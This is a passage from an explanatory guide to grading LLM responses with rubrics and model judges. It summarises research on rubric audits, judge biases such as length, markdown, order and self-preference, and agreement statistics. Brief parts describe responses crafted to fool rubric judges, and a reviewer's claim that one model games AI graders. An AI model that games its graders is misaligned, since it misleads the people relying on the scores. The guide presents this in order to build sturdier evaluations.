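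Model-written rubrics seem useful for training. In *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), several models drafted criteria for about 110,000 requests. Coarse criteria gave many responses nearly the same high score, so the models made them stricter by looking for what separated excellent responses from exceptional ones. Training on these rubrics made a 14-billion-parameter model very good at meeting rubric criteria, and it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. But meeting rubric criteria is only part of being a good model, and this model scored 27 points below GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers.

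### Auditing a rubric

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, audits shared rubrics in four ways. It checks whether each criterion is clear and covers one thing, whether different judges give similar scores, whether the rubric helps a judge predict which response people prefer, and how easily a bad response can get a high score. For the last check, one model writes a response meant to satisfy a criterion's wording but violate its purpose, a judge scores it, and another model checks whether it does violate that purpose. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and are found to violate the criterion's purpose.

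The researchers compared rubrics from six methods, including their own, and none was best on every measure. Three of them show why a team shouldn't rely on agreement alone. Krippendorff's α measures agreement much as kappa does, but works for any number of graders.

| Method that produced the rubric | Agreement among judges (α) | Fool rate | Correct predictions of people's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
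| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |

Judges agreed almost equally well with the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics, but cheats succeeded far more often against the Inverse CAI ones. Auto-Rubric has the best figures in the last two columns, but only 3% of its criteria applied to a typical request in the dataset where the researchers checked this. The fool rates are rough, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the cheats the checking model flagged.

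Roy and colleagues tried two repairs on their own rubrics. First, they dropped criteria that didn't favor the response people preferred. This raised the share of correct predictions from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the remaining criteria were less clear and applied to fewer requests. They also rewrote criteria that cheats had exploited, for example to state what should not earn credit or to cap the score when a key condition fails. This cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among judges barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). Rewriting without regard to agreement cut the fool rate to 29.9% but lowered agreement to 0.488.

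The preference repair is unsuitable for the shop's rules. Customers may well prefer replies that promise refunds the rules forbid, so a repair guided by their preferences could remove the criterion against such promises. Roy and colleagues exclude hard policy rules from their method for much the same reason.

### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. A team could find such criteria and have a model rewrite them without paying anyone to label responses. Han and Kim tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* in October 2026. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation began, but recorded them in their own version-controlled files rather than a public registry.

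The study used three collections that people had already graded: 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 criterion verdicts from HealthBench, and 360 chat responses from USR. The judges were three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5), GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the editor.

The editor first split the SummEval and USR rubrics into small clauses. Together with HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which were left unchanged, this made 75 clauses. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the material, and the researchers ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed. The editor then rewrote the 23 most disputed clauses once each, after seeing the responses the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. It never saw a human grade.

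Adding examples or detail to almost any clause might raise agreement, so Han and Kim needed a control. In a second version of each rubric, the same editor rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those not on the list. The five judges then scored the remaining four-fifths under six versions of the rubric, including the original, a general rewrite and a published grading prompt. This took 129,770 requests to the judges and cost about $237.

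| Material | Change in agreement among judges (95% interval) | Change in agreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The table compares the clarified rubric with the original. The researchers decided in advance to count a gain in agreement among judges as real only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only SummEval met that condition. On SummEval, the clarified rubric also beat the control by 0.074, so choosing the disputed clauses to clarify mattered. Agreement with people did not detectably improve on any of the three datasets. It fell on HealthBench, but the fall was not significant after correcting for nine tests.

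In all three collections, the judges agreed slightly less with people when the editor had rewritten disputed clauses than when it had rewritten random ones, although each difference was small enough to be chance. Han and Kim's suggested explanation is that an editor without human grades can't determine which reading of an unclear clause the human graders used, so it may commit every judge to the wrong one. Suppose judges disagree about whether "We'll be in touch soon" counts as a next step. If the editor rules that it does, the judges will all disagree with the returns manager, who thinks it doesn't.

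The study can't rule out a small benefit. The HealthBench edits changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the verdicts, and Borgohain and Mariathas had already shown how often HealthBench's physicians disagree. The editor came from the same model family as three of the judges and rewrote each clause only once. SummEval is still a fair test of whether judges who agree more with each other also agree more with people, because agreement among judges clearly rose there and agreement with people did not. Han and Kim recommend using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original grading instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

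Before the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response against a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. The model correctly explained that the response did ask for more information, then marked the criterion as met. This mistake should be less likely if "met" always describes something the grader can see in the reply and bad behaviour gets negative points.

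### When a criterion is missing

A reply can satisfy every criterion and still be bad. For example, none of the team's four criteria covers the promise of money "today", so a reply about an on-time return could make that promise and still earn full marks.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example: a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The response got full marks under a model-written rubric that checked only for the name. To find such gaps, the paper's system has one model write a response that satisfies the whole rubric but contains a serious defect. If another model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response then loses points and a reviewing model approves. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

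The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. Scoring with rubrics written in one step identified the better response 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Without the instruction to look for cheats, accuracy fell to 72.8%, so that instruction accounts for much of the gain.

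The refund team can test its rubric with little effort by asking a model to write the worst replies that would still score 1.0 and having the returns manager read them. This only finds defects the model can recognize, so it doesn't replace reading real conversations.

### When a total hides its parts

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, looked beyond total scores that seemed to favour AI writing. Three students of Korean language and literature graded 6 essays by school students and 24 by four LLMs, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The LLMs' essays averaged 71.79 points and the school students' essays averaged 53.44.

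The criteria for correct spelling and suitably formal style accounted for 8.19 of those points, or 44.7% of the gap. The LLMs got the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings and for style in 70. The students had the highest average on originality of content and on natural Korean phrasing, and tied for the highest on creative expression. Readers agreed fairly well about the total (an intraclass correlation of 0.605 for a single reader) but hardly at all about those three criteria (0.091 to 0.185). The total looked reliable mainly because so many of its points came from criteria that are easy to agree on.

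The rubric's design contributed to this. It gave half its points to expression, while the national framework that the readers had partly followed gives expression 10 points out of 45. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from LLMs. Even so, the LLMs would have led by about 10 points without the two formal criteria, and they stayed ahead under the other weightings that Park and Han tried. The study used six student essays and older models such as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about AI writing in general, but it shows how much a team can learn by breaking a total score down by criterion.

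Google's search summaries show the same problem in a more serious setting. They earned 38.2% of the available points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Agnoli and colleagues found that the summaries lost most of their accuracy points by leaving things out. But where physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the summaries made at least one. A reader could not tell from the overall score alone whether the summaries were incomplete or dangerous.

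The simplest fix is to report each criterion next to the total and to recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights. If model B beats model A under every set of weights that the manager and the support agent would accept, they don't need to agree on one set. But a team that reports 16 results per model can usually find one that supports the model it already prefers, so it should decide in advance which criteria matter most.

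Some failures should reject a reply outright instead of lowering its total score. If the shop can't accept barred promises, the team can fail any reply that makes one, whatever else it does well. PhysicianBench, one of the medical benchmarks described in *InclusionMed*, goes further and counts a case as a success only if the model passes every check. Absolute requirements prevent a warm tone from making up for a broken rule, but they also let a single mistake by the judge reject a good reply. If a rubric has five such requirements and the judge wrongly fails 2% of good replies on each, independently of the others, it will reject almost 10% of good replies. The refund team should therefore keep the list of absolute requirements short and check them with code wherever it can.

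## Letting a model judge, and how the three definitions compare

Writing and auditing a rubric could take the returns manager a week, so a team in a hurry may skip it. The team can instead give a strong model a customer's message and a reply and ask "How good is this reply?", or give it two replies and ask which is better. The model answers in seconds, usually with a plausible reason. But the team has given it no standard, so the shop ends up defining a good reply as one the model rates highly, perhaps for its warmth or tidy formatting.

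Those preferences often resemble people's, which is why open judging works at all, but they are still general. According to Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, most models are generalists, whereas a judge should assess replies as a specialist in the product's field would. A generalist may well rate highly a reply that refunds the late kettle against the shop's rules.

### Single scores and pairwise comparisons

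In single scoring, the judge reads one response and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. The team can then compare versions it tested months apart and set a minimum score for a launch. But nobody has defined what each score means, so one judge may give almost every competent reply an 8, and another may give the same replies a 6.

A pairwise comparison doesn't need anyone to define what a score of 7 means, but it measures only relative quality. Model B could win every comparison with model A even if both give replies that the shop would never want to send. A team can therefore use pairwise results to choose between two models, but not to decide whether a first launch is good enough.

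Teams usually report a win rate, which counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose model B wins 90 of 200 comparisons, loses 70 and ties 40. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is 110/200, or 55%. This is weak evidence that B is better, because if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 90 to 70 would turn up more than one time in ten.

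Pairwise comparison also gets expensive with many versions, since six versions make 15 pairs. Some benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline instead. Leaderboards often fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength *s* so that

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^*sᵢ* / (e^*sᵢ* + e^*sⱼ*)

This produces a tidy ranking from almost any set of verdicts, even if A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) criticises popular benchmarks because their "nice-looking" rankings can hide serious faults in the verdicts.

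The practice spread from MT-Bench, a benchmark that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 80 expert-written conversations, and a judge model either scores each answer from 1 to 10 or picks the better of two. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) recounts that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. Other benchmarks soon adopted the method. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues treat such an overall verdict as a forerunner of rubric scoring, because it doesn't divide quality into parts.

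### Order, length and style

Researchers soon noticed that judges respond to features unrelated to quality. To measure this, Soumik built pairs of responses that a fair judge should call ties and gave them to five judges. The bias score for a feature is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the response with that feature, minus the share in which it picked the other one. For example, a judge scores +0.40 for length if it picks the longer response in 60% of pairs, picks the shorter in 20%, and calls the rest ties.

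Soumik tested five judges for order bias by showing each one the same response twice, as A and as B. None had a bias above 0.04, and Soumik concludes that the problem has become negligible. This may be too optimistic, because two identical texts are easy to recognise as a tie, and order could matter more when the responses differ but are about equally good. Soumik also cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges ended up always choosing A. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to record a tie unless both verdicts pick the same response. It is still worth using, since it adds only one query per comparison.

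Soumik tested length by pairing 50 responses with versions about 2.8 times as long, and tested style by presenting the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the codes that produce headings, bold type and bullet points.

| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
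| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter response in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. The three large positive scores are less likely to be chance. In a control test, Soumik cut responses short so that the longer one was more complete, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. This suggests that the judges can detect when extra length makes a response more complete, but three of them also favored longer responses when the extra length wasn't useful.

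AlpacaEval, another benchmark, corrects for length bias by using regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' responses were equally long. The refund team could start more simply by reporting the average length of each model's replies next to the win rate. If model B's replies are twice as long and it wins mostly where the difference in length is largest, someone should read those cases.

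The preference for markdown might be reasonable if formatting made the text easier to read. Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The remedy is to remove the formatting before judging, or to give both responses the same formatting. If the shop's chat window displays markdown as stray asterisks, removing it also makes the text the judge reads closer to what the customer sees.

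Soumik also tried a combined remedy on 400 MT-Bench pairs with human labels. The judge saw each pair in both orders. Each time, it scored both responses on five general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, reasoned step by step and then gave its verdict. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 7.5 points to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gained less, and their gains could be due to chance. Flash did at least as well as Claude at about a fifteenth of the price, roughly $0.001 per comparison instead of $0.015.

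These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the biases will have changed. The tests are easy to repeat on a current judge. The refund team could write 50 plain replies, have a model pad or reformat each one without changing its content, and count how often the judge prefers the altered version.

### Self-preference, with and without a rubric

Judges also tend to favour responses written by the same model or a closely related one. To detect this, researchers have several models both write and judge responses, then compare how each judge rates its own responses with how it rates the others. They also need an independent measure of quality, because a judge that rates its own responses highly may be right. The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a model family that wrote none of the responses.

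Explicit yes/no criteria might solve the problem, since they leave less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with 12 models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using two benchmarks on which code can establish the right verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with hidden tests. The judges applied each instruction or test as a criterion.

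The researchers took the criteria that a response had really failed and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. Then

self-preference ratio = (wrong passes for the judge's own responses) / (wrong passes for unrelated models' responses)

where both figures are rates. A judge that is lenient towards everybody has a ratio of 1.

On IFEval, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 were clearly above 1. But on code problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these problems, with 97% of its verdicts right, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the judge with the strongest bias.

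GPT-5 writes good code, so its few mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the responses into four bands by how often all the judges got them wrong. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the bands but dropped to 0 in the easiest one, where strong models fail few tests. In the hardest band, gpt-oss-120b's ratio was only about 1. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect, but not most of GPT-5's. A likely cause is that a model that misunderstands a problem writes the wrong code and later approves it because of the same misunderstanding, which can happen even if it has no preference for its own work.

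The researchers also used HealthBench, where the criteria leave more to judgement. The reference was the majority vote of five judges from different model families. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 too many. Of the two Llama judges, Scout gave itself 2.6 points too many and Maverick 0.2 too few. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe something to avoid. The true effects may be larger, because the reference panel included models from the same families as most of the models it was judging.

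Judging with explicit criteria produced far less self-preference on IFEval than pairwise judging, but it did no better than asking the judge for one score based on the same criteria. Asking about each criterion separately produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together, although Huynh and colleagues had found that separate calls made judges agree more closely with people.

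A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias without removing it. The quality of the judges mattered most, and drawing them from different model families helped somewhat less. Adding judges that make the same mistakes helps little, so *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

For the refund team, this mostly affects which judge to pick. If the judge comes from model B's family, a lead of three or four points for model B may only reflect the judge's bias toward its own family. A judge unrelated to either model is the obvious choice. If there isn't a good one, the team can run one judge from each model's family and see whether the ranking changes with the judge.

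### Quality that experts find hard to judge

Some qualities are hard even for experts to judge, and using a stronger model as the judge may not solve that. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI-safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 69%, so even the best model may have been close to guessing.

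Newer models didn't do better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. That score isn't strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra does worse than guessing, since a model that guesses will score under 50% about half the time. But it is among the strongest public models, so being good at hard technical problems evidently doesn't give a model an expert's sense of which research is worth doing.

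The human figure is just as important, because if qualified people reach the labelled answer in only 77% of pairs, a judge can't be expected to score 95%. One that did would probably have learned to predict the labels from something other than quality. Choosing between two refund replies is much easier than choosing between research proposals. The shop's closest equivalent to comparing proposals might be deciding which of two refusals is more likely to keep a customer, and the returns manager may not be very good at that herself.

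Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, raises a different worry about the same model, that it is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it describes a serious problem for open judging. The better a model gets at appealing to AI graders, the less reliable its scores from them become, and a judge's general taste is easier to exploit than a list of the shop's rules.

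### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The method covers much the same biases: length, order, formatting, and leniency towards related models. Google also warns that judges often miss wrong or unsafe outputs.

The method's first step is to run the judge several times on the same response and calculate how much the scores vary. Google treats large variation as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. This check is worth an hour for any team, although it tests only the judge's reliability, not its validity.

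Google then recommends comparing the judge with human experts, using measures such as kappa that correct for chance agreement. When most responses are good, a lenient judge agrees with people most of the time even if it never catches a bad one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers. It reports that people usually validate judges by simple percentage agreement, which systematically overstates how well the judges tell good responses from bad.

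The last part is to use several judges. Separate evaluators can each score one criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy (a halo effect). Google also advises running at least two different models on the same output, and suggests that their consensus can help a team notice when its evaluation is getting worse, without immediate human review. This works if only one judge changes, but it can't reveal a mistake that both make. Han and Kim's experiment with clarified rubrics showed that judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

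MagicSchool, an education company, has published results from using repeated runs in a live product. Its AI tools handle millions of messages a month from teachers and students, and LLM judges flag possible failures for analysts to read. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that only 0.6% of the flags pointed to real failures. Such low figures are less surprising when failures are rare. If one response in 1,000 is bad, and a judge catches it but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, the judge will raise about 20 false alarms for every real failure.

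The company began running each judge several times and flagging a response only if it failed every run. It also chose the judge model separately for each of its 21 evaluators and softened the rubrics. After these changes, false alarms fell by 99%, and 49% of the remaining flags were real. The evaluators still caught every example in a synthetic set of egregious failures.

Russell doesn't claim more than that about missed failures. A team copying the method should be careful, because requiring unanimous fails will let through more of the subtle failures, and softening a rubric changes the definition of good. This may be the right trade for monitoring millions of messages with a few analysts. But for the refund team's rule on barred promises, a missed failure costs money, while a false alarm before release takes only a minute of the manager's time.

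### Two replies under three definitions

The two replies from the shop that counts 30 days from purchase show how the definitions differ. One wrongly gives 60 days. The other correctly gives 30 but doesn't say when they begin.

Suppose the shop's rubric gives 5 points for the correct length of the return period, 3 for saying when it starts and 2 for wording the customer can follow. It subtracts 8 for a false statement of policy. The open judge's verdicts in the table are invented, but plausible for a judge that hasn't seen the policy.

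| Standard | "…within 60 days of purchase" | "You have thirty days to send it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, with an LLM judge | Fail | Pass |
| Rubric | (3 + 2 − 8) / 10 = −0.3 | (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 |
| Open judgement, single score | 8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Open judgement, pairwise | Wins | Loses |

A judge with a reference answer tells the right reply from the wrong one, whereas counting shared words ranked the wrong one higher. A strict judge might also fail the second reply for leaving out the purchase date, so the team should decide in advance whether that matters. The rubric shows exactly what the second reply lacks, but only because somebody thought to make the purchase date a criterion. The open judge compares a complete, professional sentence offering a generous return period with a casual one offering a shorter period, and nothing in its input shows that the first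 is false.

The team could paste the policy into the open judge's prompt, and a good judge would then probably prefer the correct reply, but the policy would be serving as a reference answer. The judge would still decide how much weight to give the mistake compared with the tone.

The three definitions also differ in what they cost and how they fail.

| | Reference answer | Rubric | Open judgement |
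|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | One answer or end state per test request | Days of an expert's time, and an audit | A short prompt |
| Running | Almost nothing with code; one short call with an LLM judge | One call for all criteria, or one for each | One call for a single score; two for a pair, to reverse the order |
| Open-ended responses | Covers only the facts in the reference | Covers whatever the experts thought of | Covers everything the judge notices |
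| Typical error | Fails a good response that nobody expected | Passes a response whose fault isn't on the list | Rewards length, formatting or a related model |
| When the product changes | Somebody must update the affected answers | Somebody must revise some criteria | Nothing to update, but the judge doesn't know of the change |
| When the judge changes | No effect with code; a small one with an LLM judge | Needs a new check of the verdicts | The definition of good changes too |

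The last row matters when a provider retires the judge model. A team that relies on open judging loses its standard as well as its grader, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable. If the team has a rubric, the new judge may apply it a little differently, but the team can see which criteria are affected.

Running a model judge now costs so little that the price will seldom decide which approach a team chooses. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) paid about $2.10 for Gemini 3 Flash to check one model's responses to 981 conversations against 8,408 yes/no criteria. The expert's time costs more, and the team needs it to define a good response whichever grader it uses.

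### One overall verdict or several separate ones

Prosa also allows a direct comparison between overall scores and separate criteria. It consists of 1,000 conversations that Brazilian users had with chatbots. Three judges from different companies graded 16 models' responses in two ways. In one, the judge saw a checklist but gave a single score from 1 to 10. In the other, the judge answered yes or no to every item on the checklist, and the model's score was the percentage of items its responses met.

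| Method | Models with the same rank under every pair of judges, at worst | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 7 of 16 | 2.24 points |
| Separate verdicts | 14 of 16 | 2.22 points |
| Separate verdicts, after removing weak criteria | 16 of 16 | 3.26 points |

When the judges gave overall scores, they disagreed even about which model came first. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while GPT-4.1 and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 ranked GPT-5.2 first. When Malaquias Junior and colleagues added up the judges' verdicts on the checklist items themselves, the judges disagreed little. The checklist was the same in both cases, so the difference came from who combined the items.

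The perfect agreement in the last row is partly a result of how the researchers chose the criteria. They dropped 35% of them after seeing how the same judges had graded the same 16 models. The dropped criteria included any that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The 14 of 16 in the row above is better evidence. Both results still measure only agreement among judges, using criteria that GPT-5.2 wrote after reading responses from three strong models, including its own. Judges can agree perfectly on a ranking that people would reject.

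*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with people and found that separate verdicts did not always produce the closest agreement. It measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In one method, the judge applied the rubric and gave one overall score. Another combined separate scores for each trait, and a third turned the rubric into a checklist.

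| Task and judge | One overall score | Separate trait scores | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Trait scores were best on essays and worst on summaries. Human raters gave overall scores in both cases, so the kind of human score can't explain the difference. It may arise because a summary that omits the main point is nearly worthless, however well it reads. An overall verdict can reflect this, but in a plain average, good scores on other traits can offset a bad score for completeness. However, these were 2024 models, and even the best figures for summaries are low.

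A judge's verdict on a rule can change when it checks many rules at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a rule by itself and then on the same rule inside a longer list. In one example, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this response broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violations when it checked the response against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the rule.

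The inconsistency was nearly always toward leniency, and it grew with the number of rules for every model tested. Training the judge and writing clearer rules reliably helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not. Liao and colleagues are concerned with rulebooks that can run to thousands of rules, so four criteria for refund replies should cause much less trouble. A rule that the shop can't risk breaking is still worth checking in a separate call to the judge.

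A judge's overall verdict also can't be relied on to summarize its separate scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* measures how far judges' overall verdicts follow from their own scores on each factor, and finds that many widely used judges don't apply the scheme they were given. Some of RubricBench's judges correctly identified that a response failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway.

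The refund team can use such conflicts by basing the score on separate verdicts and also asking the judge once, with the full rubric and the policy in view, whether the reply is acceptable overall. The answers will usually match. If a reply passes every criterion but the judge rejects it overall, the manager should read it, since the judge may have detected a fault that nobody has written down, such as the promise of money "today". If the judge accepts a reply overall even though it fails a criterion, either the criterion is too strict or the judge has accepted a broken rule because the tone was good.

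### Choosing a definition for each criterion

A team doesn't have to choose one definition for the whole product. It can take its criteria one at a time.

1. Ask whether the right result is fixed before the model responds. If it is, write it down as a reference answer or a final state, and let code check it. Use an LLM judge only if correct responses can be worded in many ways, and give that judge the reference.
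2. If many responses would be acceptable, ask the expert to say what separates a good one from a bad one. Write her answer as a yes/no criterion and have a second person grade some responses with it. If the two mostly agree, it belongs in the rubric.
3. If she can't put it into words, show her pairs of responses and ask which is better. A week later, show her the same pairs in the opposite order. If her choices hold, she can recognise the quality without being able to define it, and an LLM judge can try to imitate her in pairwise comparisons.
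4. If her choices don't hold, leave the criterion out of the score. No judge can match a preference that changes from week to week.

For the refund assistant, the 30-day limit, the hand-over above $100 and the accuracy of what the reply says about returns all stop at the first step. Code can check the first two, but checking accuracy needs a judge with the written policy. Telling the customer what to do next and not questioning their honesty are rubric criteria.

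That leaves what the manager calls "sounding like us". She has tried to define it twice and disliked both definitions. Suppose she compares 40 pairs of replies, then compares the same pairs a week later and makes the same choice in 35 of them. Choosing at random would give about 20 matches, so she is responding to a real difference between the replies. The team can now remove the formatting from the two models' replies, have a judge model from an unrelated family compare them in both orders, and see how often it agrees with her. Including a few of her past choices in the prompt as examples may help.

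The manager should also write a line about why she preferred each reply. After 40 pairs she may notice that she keeps rejecting replies that apologise more than once or that call the customer "valued". She can add these faults to the rubric, so that less depends on the open judge.

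## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting its score

Suppose the refund team has built an LLM judge that checks only whether everything a reply says about returns matches the written policy. The team runs both models on 1,000 test requests, and the judge passes 80% of model A's replies and 82% of model B's. (These and the shop's other numbers are invented.) Before interpreting the two-point difference, the team needs to know how often the judge wrongly passes replies and how often it wrongly fails them. To measure this, it needs replies that a qualified person has also graded.

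### The labelled replies

The hamel.dev guide recommends that a trusted expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure that needs an LLM judge. The team then divides them into three sets:

- 10% to 20% are examples that may appear in the judge's prompt.
- 40% to 45% are for tuning. The engineers compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's, change the prompt and try again.
- 40% to 45% are for one final test, and nobody looks at them before then.

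With 150 labels, the sets might have 20, 65 and 65 replies. The last set must not be used during tuning, because every change to the prompt fits the judge slightly more closely to the tuning replies, even if none of them appears in the prompt. If the judge does much worse on the final test than in tuning, the engineers should revise the prompt and will then need a new test set.

Some disagreements arise because the judge lacks a fact, such as the delivery date, or because the returns manager may have mislabelled a reply. The guide therefore advises reading several disagreements before giving the prompt to an automatic tuning tool, which would try to make up for a missing fact by rewording the prompt.

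Both the tuning set and the test set should have 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. Fails are harder to find. If 15% of replies misstate the policy, the manager would have to read about 400 random replies to find the minimum of 60 fails for the two sets. She can find them faster by looking where failures are likely, such as late returns and orders collected in person. She shouldn't use the judge to find them, because she would get only failures it can already detect, and the test would then overstate how well it detects failures.

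The human labels are used to measure the judge's sensitivity, the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails. (The guide calls a failure the "positive" result, so its true positive rate is specificity here.) A judge with low specificity lets wrong policy terms reach customers, and one with low sensitivity wastes the manager's time on good replies.

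Thirty responses that humans labeled as fails are enough to show that a judge is poor, but not to measure its specificity precisely. If the judge catches 21 of the 30, its specificity is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 52% to 83%.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

When most replies are good, a judge that catches no bad replies can have higher percentage agreement with human labels than one that catches most of them. Suppose the manager labels 100 replies and passes 90. A judge that passes everything agrees with 90 of the labels. A judge that passes 81 of the 90 good replies and fails 8 of the 10 bad ones agrees with 89.

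| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that makes distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the manager | 90% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

The useless judge has the higher agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the two staff members used earlier to compare their own grades, puts the two judges in the right order. The second judge passes 83 replies in all, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.764, and

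κ = (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53

For the first judge, chance agreement is already 0.90, so kappa is zero.

Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad replies. If the manager had labelled 50 good and 50 bad replies, the second judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a kappa of 0.70. When a team compares judges on different sets of replies, a difference in kappa may therefore come from the sets rather than the judges. Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, doesn't depend on the mix. It is 0.70 on both sets, zero for a judge that passes everything, and 1 for a perfect judge. *J* doesn't show whether sensitivity and specificity are far apart, though, so the team should report both as well.

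### How well people agree with each other

On some tasks, the kappa between two experts would be no higher than 0.53. HealthBench allows a direct comparison between its automatic grader and physicians, because physicians checked the same kind of verdict that the grader produces.

OpenAI's 2025 paper on HealthBench used macro F1 to measure how well its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. A grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and it scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

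Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time and marked 77% of criteria as met. At those rates, two physicians would have a macro F1 of about 0.68 and a kappa of about 0.36, so the grader agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would.

This result is more reassuring about the grader than about the benchmark, because a grader as good as one physician is still wrong, by the physicians' own standard, in a large share of the difficult cases.

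### The alternative annotator test

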